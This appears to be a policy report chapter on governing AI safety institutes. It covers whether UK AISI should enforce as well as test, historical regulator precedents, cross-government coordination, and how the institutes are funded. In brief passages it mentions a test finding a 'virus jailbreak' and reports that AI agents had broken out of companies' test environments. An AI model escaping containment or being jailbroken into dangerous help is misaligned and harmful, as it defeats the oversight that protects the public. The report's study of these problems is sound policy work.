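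A power to demand access to models is roughly as strong as the loss a company would suffer by leaving the market, and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's. The power would still be useful against a company that merely finds testing inconvenient. It might even help a company that wants to cooperate, because the company could tell the US government that it had no choice.

The government has not yet asked for such a power. In August Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing if necessary (ITPro's *Reports*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that his October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). At the end of November the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with evaluations (10 Downing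 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

### The case for keeping them apart

The main argument for separation is about candour:

1. Testers need information that only a developer's staff can give them, such as which safeguards they finished in a hurry.
2. Staff reveal less to an office that can punish their company.
3. An office that both tests and enforces can punish their company.

Conclusion: a combined office will learn less about the models it tests.

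Aviation provides some support for the claim that people tell an enforcer less. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many pilots distrusted an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to collect the reports and remove the names. NASA still runs the system. But an AI company, unlike an individual pilot, has lawyers who will probably check what its staff tell any part of the government.

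Separate offices also don't guarantee candour. If UK AISI passed everything it learned to a regulator, a company would have as much reason to keep quiet as if the two were one office, but if it passed nothing, the regulator could not act on the most dangerous findings. The law would have to specify what the testers hand over. One reasonable rule would require the testers to send the regulator every test result that shows a serious danger, but let them keep engineers' explanations and early drafts, and forbid anyone to use that material as evidence for a fine.

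A second worry is that enforcement would distort the science. A company facing a fine of €1.2 billion will hire experts to challenge the test that led to the fine. Officials may prefer established tests they can defend in court, even when a newer, less certain test would reveal more. UK AISI doesn't have to win a case, so it could publish the Zero Energy results along with reasons for doubting what they mean for real networks. This worry is still mostly speculative for AI because the AI Office's powers are so new.

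### The case for putting them together

Supporters of a combined office start from what happens after the test:

1. A finding reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.
2. A company may have commercial reasons not to act.
3. A separate regulator has to understand the finding before it can order anything, which takes time and specialists.

Conclusion: the office that makes the finding should be able to enforce it.

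Companies have reasons not to act on a tester's findings. SCL reports that developers told the Commons committee they would not release unsafe models, but that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Governments can ignore a finding too. Nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the US centre, as Transformer points out, which helps explain why it was sidelined in summer 2026.

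These facts support giving somebody the power to act, but that could be a separate regulator. The case for a single office depends on how much delay comes from doing the work twice. Suppose UK AISI needs two weeks to confirm the virus jailbreak, and a regulator needs another two weeks to repeat the test. The company will have released the model a week before the order arrives. But the law could allow the regulator to rely on UK AISI's result and hear only the company's objections, which might take a few days. The regulator would still need some engineers to judge the objections. However, a second test may catch a mistake before a company loses a great deal of money.

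LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes a law against the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans, and argues that UK AISI's technical expertise makes it a good choice to enforce the ban. The institute does have this expertise, but it acquired it partly by working with companies that volunteered their models. To continue this cooperation under the proposed law, companies that openly aim to build superintelligence would have to share information with the body responsible for stopping them.

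### What two parliamentary committees want

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) instead calls for a new regulator separate from UK AISI. It also calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

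According to SCL, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The rules would apply during development as well as after release, which is sensible because AI agents had recently broken out of companies' test environments, and a rule about releases would not have helped there.

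The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards. The right-hand column of the table shows how much of each gap UK AISI could close without a new law.

| Missing or weak safeguard | What UK AISI can do without a new law |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and acceptable risk | Give ministers evidence |
| Legal power to get access to models | Ask for access |
| Independent checks of developers' safety claims | Check the claims of companies that agree |
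| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Advise companies |
| Compulsory safety assessments before high-risk releases | Assess the models it receives |
| Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses | Collect voluntary reports |
| Power to stop unsafe development or release | Warn the company and ministers |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Test these models first, if the company agrees |
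| Liability and routes to compensation | Very little |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Very little |

The institute can address most of these gaps only if a company or a minister cooperates. That dependence probably matters most when a release can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes an "open-weight" model, anyone can download and copy it, so a warning that the company ignored before release is useless afterwards. Whether the tester is also the regulator makes little difference to liability and whistleblowing, because Parliament could change those laws and leave most of the enforcement to the courts.

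In September another committee, the cross-house Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for a single AI regulator. Its chair wants the regulator to set policy, monitor performance and have enough power to enforce the rules (the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). The regulator would be independent and established in law, and could write codes of practice and impose sanctions (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). It would also be the central point of contact for people worried about how an organisation uses AI.

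The two committees disagree about who should make policy. The Commons committee leaves ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, while the human rights committee's chair would have the regulator set policy. The human rights committee is also concerned with a much wider range of AI, including systems that discriminate against people or invade their privacy. Handling complaints about recruitment software takes different skills from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and there will probably be far more complaints than tests.

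Existing regulators might handle some of those complaints. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the human rights committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The Office has an interest in saying so, but if it is even partly right, a new regulator could concentrate on frontier models and leave most everyday uses of AI to regulators that already know the relevant law.

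### Licensing private testers

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have private organisations do much of the checking. It would move the US centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee "independent verification organisations", which would audit companies' models. Transformer reports that frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

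The government would thus regulate the testers more tightly than the models. If an auditor found the virus jailbreak and recommended a delay, the company could still release the model on time. The finding might have some effect, though, because a court or insurer that obtained the audit could later ask why the company had ignored it.

If companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to please them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage investments the banks wanted to sell, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The centre could reduce the danger by assigning an auditor to each company. It could also retest some models at random and take away the licence of an auditor who had missed an obvious flaw. Either way, the government would need good testers of its own.

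The draft has little chance of becoming law in its original form. It would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

### Recommending without ordering

A public body can evidently change a lot without the power to give orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five of those it has closed.

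The acceptance rate somewhat overstates how often recipients act, because it excludes open recommendations. If the board issues 100 recommendations, closes 60 and counts 48 of those as accepted, its rate is 80%, although recipients have so far acted on fewer than half of the 100. Recipients may also accept the cheap recommendations and refuse the expensive ones. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for technology that automatically stops trains before they collide. Railways resisted the cost for decades. Congress required the technology on many lines in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

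The board also has powers that UK AISI lacks. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take the flight recorders and compel companies to hand over evidence. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends him. Many recommendations go to the FAA, which can turn them into binding rules. The board's record is therefore evidence for having a tester with guaranteed access working alongside a separate regulator, much as the Commons committee proposes. It is weak evidence that an institute relying on companies' voluntary cooperation would do as well.

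The FAA also works much faster than the board. When a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024, the FAA grounded similar planes the next day, but the board took nearly 18 months to finish its investigation. An AI regulator would likewise need to stop a release on an early warning, before the testers fully understood the flaw.

Another reason to keep investigators separate is that an accident may be partly the regulator's fault. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 largely for this reason. If the AI Office found nothing wrong with a model and someone then used it to attack a power station, the office would have to investigate its own mistake.

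UK AISI could follow the board in publishing how many of its recommendations companies had accepted, refused or left unanswered. This would need no new law, and UK AISI wouldn't have to describe flaws that companies had not yet fixed. If companies accepted nearly all the important recommendations, the case for a regulator would be weaker. If they refused many of them, ministers would have much better evidence for a bill.

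### Promoting a technology while policing it

The best-known American case of splitting a regulator is the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954 it had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including some government reactor scientists, thought it had played down doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. The division that developed new reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research, and it put a future type of reactor ahead of safety tests for the type companies were already building.

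In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between two agencies. A research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over developing nuclear energy, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing.

This case is a poor argument for separating testers from regulators, because Congress gave the new regulator its own office for safety research. The regulator could both study reactors and license them, but Congress did not give it the old commission's job of promoting nuclear power. Attitudes still changed slowly, since many of the regulator's staff came from the commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced regulation.

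The AI Office has a similar conflict, because it began with units to promote AI research and adoption alongside those for safety and regulation. The US centre would have it too if it licensed auditors from inside the Commerce Department. According to SCL, the Commons committee hopes that Britain's skill at testing AI can become the basis of a major export industry. The officials who promote those exports should not work for the new regulator, because they will not want to offend the large AI companies that might buy British testing.

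## Coordination across government

A tester and a regulator in separate offices have to pass findings to each other, and a serious finding usually concerns other ministries too. Suppose UK AISI discovers that a new model can break into hospital networks. The health department has to warn hospitals, the National Cyber Security Centre to advise on repairs, and another department to talk to the company, while the Treasury controls the money for new equipment. If each waits for another to act first, the hospitals stay vulnerable even though everyone agrees about the danger.

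Coordination means getting these organisations to follow a common plan. Governments use the word for anything from a mailing list to a cabinet decision, so it helps to ask what a particular coordinator can do:

- share information, by sending the finding to every department that needs it;
- convene, by getting the departments into one meeting;
- assign tasks, by telling the health department to warn hospitals by Friday;
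- hold money back, by refusing to release a department's AI funds until it has sent the warning;
- settle disputes, by deciding who pays when two departments each expect the other to.

Almost any coordinator can share information and hold meetings, which is enough when departments want to act but don't know what the others are doing. Assigning a task to an unwilling department requires authority, usually from a minister or the head of government.

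Few coordinating bodies have power over other departments' money. The White House drug policy office has some, because its director reviews other departments' drug budgets and can refuse to certify one as adequate. In 1997 the director refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget because he thought it was too small. The president still decides what to request from Congress, so a refusal mostly ensures that the president hears about the disagreement.

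### Lead agency, committee or network

A lead agency is a department or body responsible for a subject across government. It has its own staff and budget, so it can start work at once and follow a problem every day. But it usually has the same rank as the departments it coordinates, and they can ignore it. In EUROSAI's parallel audit, most countries had put a specific authority in charge of AI in the public sector, yet half named governance and coordination as a barrier.

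A committee of ministers or senior officials can settle disputes because its members can commit their departments. But they are busy and may meet only every few weeks, so the committee needs a small secretariat to prepare decisions, record what each member promised, and check whether they did it. The EU's committee of national experts on AI had neither terms of reference nor a strong mandate, and left research uncoordinated.

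President Biden's White House AI Council was a stronger committee. Its members were top officials from many departments, and his deputy chief of staff convened it. In January 2024, agencies reported that they had completed every action due within 90 days of Biden's executive order on AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024). A deadline and a chair close to the president probably helped. But the agencies were assessing their own work, and Stanford researchers later could not confirm some of what the White House listed as complete.

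In a network of equals, members share information and agree on common methods, but none can give orders to another. Networks are cheap and easy to join. They suit technical work where every member gains from agreement, such as choosing a common format for test results.

The table applies this to the delivery failures that auditors found in national AI strategies. Its entries are inferences from what each coordinator can do, because nobody has compared the three arrangements in AI safety programmes.

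| Delivery failure | Lead agency | Committee with a secretariat | Network of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No owner | Prevents it for the agency's own work | Can name an owner and replace one who does nothing | Needs a volunteer |
| No money attached | Can spend only its own budget | Can find money if the finance minister takes part | Cannot prevent it |
| No monitoring | Can monitor if others have to supply data | Can monitor, but may rely on departments' own reports | Can agree on common measures |
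| Pilots that do not grow | Can pay for the next stage of its own pilots | Can order wider use, but rarely sees small projects | Can tell other members what worked |
| Late delivery | Notices early, but cannot overrule other departments | Can remove an obstacle, but only when it meets | Can only remind members |

A lead agency and a committee make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The agency can do the daily work and take a dispute to the committee when another department refuses to act. This only works if the agency has a right to put items on the committee's agenda, because otherwise a department can win a dispute by keeping it away from ministers.

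### Who decided on Mythos and Fable?

In summer 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, limiting their supply to foreigners. The Commerce Department formally made the decision. The US centre is part of that department and in theory coordinates federal agencies on AI risks, although no law gives it this task.

According to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among people who could sway President Trump. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, both took part, as did several business leaders and David Sacks, who had earlier been the White House's AI czar. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence, although his department signed the decision.

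Transformer also cites a Politico report that named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, none of whom worked at the centre. They were the national cyber director, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the Commerce under secretary for industry and security, and three White House aides.

The centre did contribute technical work. It seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and the centre's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer reports that on the Monday after the first discussions, Fall met people from Anthropic and the government to discuss technical questions. But the pressure on the Commerce Department to reopen access came from Bessent and Wiles, while a deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for demands friendlier to industry.

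Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. This is plausible, but it rests largely on reports of private conversations, and influence is hard to see from outside. If the centre's tests showed that Mythos was dangerous, officials who restricted it may have been following the evidence. Export controls also affect trade and diplomacy, which the centre's engineers have no special knowledge of, so it was reasonable for others to make the final decision.

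The lack of a fixed place for technical evidence is more clearly a problem. Senior officials from several offices were already talking to each other, so another meeting would not have helped much. A rule might have helped if it required testers to give decision-makers a written assessment before the government restricts a model or lifts a restriction, and required the decision-makers to record how they used it. In an emergency, the testers could report by telephone and write the assessment within a week. Officials could still overrule the testers, but Congress could later find out that they had done so.

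### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. If the force's 120 days run from that meeting, they end on 12 February 2027.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael of the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The members could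 therefore commit several powerful departments to joint action if they agreed.

Each vice chair leads a committee, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's covers incident reports and the government's response, Kupor's critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's law enforcement. Kupor is a surprising choice because his agency manages the government's workforce, while an agency in the Department of Homeland Security normally coordinates infrastructure protection. Clayton and the national cyber director lead a separate group on the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

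The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton said Sacks would lead the risk study. Sacks knows the subject, but he was a main participant in the dispute over Mythos and Fable, so it would be better for someone outside that dispute to review the study before publication.

Incident reporting could be the Force's most useful task. It plans to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the Force told the companies to report such incidents. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require these reports, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

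By December the Force had obtained some dated commitments. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The Force's first term ends 12 days later, which leaves very little time to check whether six companies have kept their promises. A permanent secretariat could check in the spring.

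### The British cabinet committee

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street describes the committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. A British cabinet committee can make decisions that bind the whole government, so this one should be able to assign tasks and settle disputes. A later prime minister could abolish it without Parliament's approval.

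Technical advice reached the top of government quickly in this case. UK AISI wrote to Burnham over the weekend, and he read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs on the Monday, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. But a warning followed by a new committee is an easier test of coordination than a decision that costs a department money or delays a popular product.

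Burnham also told the MPs that he had needed persuading to give the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet, and was now extremely relieved that he had. The seat should help Narayan raise disputes with ministers of equal rank.

| | Super Intelligence Force | UK cabinet committee on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Andy Burnham, prime minister |
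| Other members | Three vice chairs; also Vance, Bessent and Hegseth | The announcement names none |
| Reports to | President Trump and Susie Wiles | The prime minister chairs it himself |
| Main tasks | Coordinate agencies, study risks, set up incident reporting, follow up the accord | Oversee the government's work on AI, covering both its benefits and its risks |
| End date | 120 days, with a possible extension | None announced |
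| Not yet clear | Whether it can overrule an agency; how the US centre's test results will reach it | Who will run its secretariat; whether UK AISI will attend; how often it will meet |

Britain already had another coordinator at the centre of government, the AI Taskforce that the prime minister set up in July under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Downing Street did not explain in its November announcement how the taskforce and the new committee would divide the work. The two could work together if the taskforce helps departments use AI and the committee settles disputes about risk, but that division needs to be set out in writing.

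Britain also has an older and much less visible team, the Central AI Risk Function. The government set it up inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology after a 2023 white paper proposed central monitoring of AI risks. Britain leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators, each responsible for its own field, so a risk that falls between two fields may be no regulator's responsibility. The team's job was to identify and assess such risks across the economy. It could point out a gap to a department or regulator, but it had no power to make anyone fill it.

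The team may no longer operate under that name in December 2026, but the new committee will need the team's work either way. Ministers who meet occasionally cannot keep track of every risk themselves, and without a shared list they will tend to discuss whatever was in the news that week.

### Coordination between countries

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ministers launched at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, has to work as a network of equals because no government has authority over its members. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), its founding statement set no specific goals or ways of working together, but listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and jointly developing tests. CSIS warned that joint work would take staff time and possibly money, and advised the members to choose clear priorities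 and deadlines.

The network began without formal procedures for making decisions or admitting members. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, called it more a gathering of organisations than an organisation. They proposed a secretariat, joint funding, and full voting rights for countries with established institutes. Under their proposal, Britain and the United States would probably have had permanent seats in the secretariat, while other members took turns.

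A secretariat would help reduce late delivery by noticing when a member had not done its share. Votes would have limited force, because a government that lost a vote on sharing test results could still refuse to share them.

By February 2026 the members were using a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The name fits their joint testing. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute published the results of a joint exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Two earlier exercises partly covered how models behave in different languages.

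The main aim of the exercise on agents was to improve test methods. If two institutes give the same model the same task and get different scores, the cause may be a translation, a software setting or the way someone marked the answers. An institute testing alone might never notice the problem. Better methods are useful even when no member learns anything new about a dangerous model.

Britain and the United States also worked together more closely outside the network. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together and to share research, access to models and staff. They then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December. Two institutes with close intelligence ties can share material that a group of ten cannot. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to provide a model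 if they know the results will circulate widely, and that governments may not want to share findings on cyberattacks with every member.

None of these arrangements gave Britain a right to test American models. During the block on new models in autumn 2026, Britain had to negotiate, because the network could not overrule a member. The network can save governments from developing the same test ten times and make their results easier to compare, but a government that needs guaranteed access will have to get it through its own laws or a binding agreement with another government.

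### Does a coordinator add another approval?

Departments often complain that a coordinator slows them down. Before they can act, they have to explain their plan to an office that knows less about it, wait for an answer, and perhaps change the plan to satisfy people who will not have to carry it out.

Critics have called Clayton's own office an extra layer of bureaucracy for two decades. Congress created his post, director of national intelligence, in 2004, after an inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks found that agencies had not shared what they knew. In August 2025 a previous director announced that she would cut the office's staff by more than 40%.

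The Justice Department's new task force on AI could meet the same objection. It is meant to stop different offices from pursuing conflicting cases, and it is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI and before they seek charges. Prosecutors don't formally need its permission, but a careful one may well wait for a reply, which would turn the notice into a request for approval in practice.

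In the approval-chain model, a safety fund that needs ten separate approvals, each with a 90% chance, has a 35% chance of getting them all. Adding the coordinator as an eleventh lowers that to 31%. If the coordinator instead replaces five of the ten approvals with one, the fund needs only six, and its chance rises to 53%. Even a coordinator who replaces none can make up for the extra step by making the other approvers slightly more willing, raising the chance of each of their approvals from 90% to 91%.

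A coordinator is worth having if it removes approvals or makes them easier to get. The rules could encourage this by requiring departments to notify the coordinator of a plan but letting them go ahead if it has not objected within ten working days. If it does object, it could be required to give reasons and take the dispute to ministers within a fixed time, so that a plan cannot be dropped without a decision. It could also publish each year how many plans it had delayed, and for how long.

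Urgent warnings should not have to wait for the cabinet committee. If UK AISI finds a flaw in hospital networks on a Friday night, it should warn the National Cyber Security Centre at once and tell the committee on Monday.

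## How the body is funded and how it funds others

UK AISI can warn hospitals on a Friday night only if it already has engineers and computers, and it has to pay for them in quiet weeks too. Governments often set budgets one year at a time. A body with only one year's funding can't safely promise a university a three-year grant, so the university can't be sure of its funding either.

### How secure is the money?

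| Source of money | Who can cut it | How far ahead the body can plan | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, every year | A year at most | US centre |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry or a new government | Three or four years | UK AISI |
| One-off award or loan | Hardly anyone, once the money has arrived | Until the money runs out | US centre in 2024 |
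| Endowment | Nobody in government, though falling markets reduce the income | Decades | Wallsten's proposed institution |

An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend a stated sum. In the United States the financial year starts on 1 October, but Congress often passes appropriations late. Its negotiators published their deal for fiscal 2026 in January, three months into the year, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. A draft of the 2027 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), has a print date of 12 November, six weeks into that year. Until appropriations pass, agencies usually operate under a temporary law that continues last year's spending and rarely lets them start anything new.

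Even after Congress votes, the executive branch reviews NIST's plan for spending the money. The timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows NIST carrying out the 2026 budget while waiting for Congress to decide on 2027 and preparing its request for 2028. A centre inside NIST could easily get its money with only half the year left to spend it.

Annual votes can also protect an agency. For 2026 the White House wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by about 57%, but Congress cut it by nearly 4%. Congress also mostly ignored the other cuts the administration wanted at science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The bill stopped agencies from cutting a programme's staff or money by more than 5% without congressional approval. If the centre counts as a programme, this rule gave its budget more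 legal protection than its director had.

In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years in a spending review. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a government with a majority can expect to win. A change of government is a larger risk. In August 2024 new ministers cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects that their predecessors had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. They revived the supercomputer less than a year later, but this was too late to keep any researchers who had already taken other jobs.

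### What the published figures mean

The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set this sum as a maximum. It instructed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million of that on expanding the work through the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could comply with both instructions by giving the centre $6 million and spending the other $49 million elsewhere.

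The centre also got $10 million in 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to agencies' technology (*TMF FY24 Annual Report*, 2024). The fund began as a lender, but since 2021 it has let many agencies repay only part of what they receive. Representative Haley Stevens called the centre's award a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, so the centre may have little to repay. The award brought its total funding to about $40 million over three years, or a little over $13 million a year.

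NIST's director said the award would "build the foundation" of the new institute, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). One-off money suits equipment purchases, but it can't pay the people who will use the equipment three years later. Representative Stevens wanted "consistent and sufficient appropriations" instead. She and Representative Obernolte had already asked for another $10 million in the regular budget, but their request was refused.

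The fund is not a dependable source either. Its legal authority expired one December, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Awarded $28 million To Modernize Technology Infrastructure*. It was investing again by October 2026, when *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported four new projects worth $83 million at three other departments.

Obernolte's House bill sets funding for the centre at $20 million a year. As Roll Call explains, the bill would only authorise this funding, so Congress would still have to vote to provide the money each year and could choose a smaller sum. Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

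According to a Bloomberg column in Mint, UK AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The annual budget probably comes out of the £240 million, which would last about three years and eight months at that rate. That is close to the period of the 2025 spending review, which set day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and investment budgets for a year longer. The £120 million that the government promised in autumn 2026 would pay for nearly two more years at the same rate.

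At roughly $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's annual budget is about $86 million, more than eight times the American centre's appropriation. Transformer's estimate of nearly six times may be based on figures from another year. The American sponsor's $100 million would give the two bodies roughly equal budgets.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened with C$50 million over five years. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) promises C$50 million to expand the institute's research, risk monitoring and model evaluations, but gives no dates. The EU's AI Office began with about €46.5 million moved from existing EU programmes.

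### Why a constant budget may buy less each year

Three years at $10 million looks stable, but the centre's work may be getting more expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a test loses value as models improve. If every model answers a question correctly, or none does, the question can't show which model is better. In their model, the usefulness *d* of a question is

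d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers have trained on the question or adapted their models to it. A question with *z* at 0.5 is half as useful as a fresh one. As *c* rises, testers need harder questions, which few experts can write.

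They also argue that companies will spend too little on tests. Suppose a test costs $1 million to build and is worth $3 million to everyone who relies on its results, but the company that builds it can earn only 20% of that value, or $600,000. The company would lose $400,000, so it won't build the test even though society would gain $2 million. A government can pay for the test because it doesn't need to recover the cost from users.

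This is a good argument for public money, but it doesn't show whether Congress should vote for $20 million or $100 million. The rising cost of questions and the company's small share of the benefit are assumptions in the model. The evidence on experts' prices comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and gains when people think they are scarce.

The formula also fits safety testing imperfectly. If no model can complete a test of weapon-making, the test doesn't rank the models, but a government would still very much want to know that none can. The test stops being useful to the government in this way only when models can pass it.

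### Choosing, paying and following up

UK AISI's Alignment Project funds research into keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with what people intend. By February 2026 the institute and its partners had raised £27 million and chosen a first group of 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute. That averages £450,000 per project if none of the money is kept for later rounds. One of the partners is CIFAR, which runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It contributed C$1 million for four Canadian projects, each receiving up to C$165,000 a year, as Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. If all four receive the maximum, the money will last about 18 months.

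The Canadian research programme has C$27 million in total (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Its first ten "Catalyst" grants each provided C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, so the other two projects received about C$1.4 million between them.

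A grant scheme like these usually works as follows:

1. The funder decides what kind of research it wants. The Canadian programme chose to begin with current and emerging risks, leaving aside the longer-term possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. It also excluded research on AI's environmental effects. These decisions ruled out some good proposals before anyone had read them.
2. It publishes a call that states who can apply and for how much. In October 2025 CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, who could receive up to C$70,000 a year for two years.
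3. Officials remove ineligible applications, outside experts score the rest, and a panel ranks them. A funder can save applicants work by asking for a short outline first, as CIFAR did in 2026 when it looked for up to three larger research networks (Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*).
4. The funder and the winner's university sign the grant agreement, which should also cover publication and delays.
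5. The funder pays in instalments. Paying in advance helps small teams that have no savings, while paying after each completed stage makes it easier to stop a failing project.
6. The team sends reports, and the funder decides whether to continue, change or end the project. After the last payment, somebody should check whether anyone used the results.

Selection can take months. UK AISI opened its Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants, worth up to £200,000 each, in October 2024 and announced the 20 winners in April 2025. Canadian social scientists had to apply for CIFAR's awards by mid-November 2025, and *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) announced eight winners at the end of March. Winners may have heard earlier than the public, but they then have to hire people. A researcher on a one-year grant may start looking for the next job after six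 months.

Grants are a slow way to respond to a new model. For urgent questions, a body could keep a small part of its fund for grants of, say, £20,000 that two officials can approve within a week.

### Who controls an evaluation?

A grant can pay for a test without giving the testers much control over it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, propose a framework for finding out who has control. It has four parts:

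- Power covers who designs the test and who controls the computers, data, funding and models it needs.
- Access covers the terms on which testers can use these resources, and for how long.
- Adequacy covers whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the AI.
- Independence covers whether testers can choose what to test, publish the results and continue without a provider's approval.

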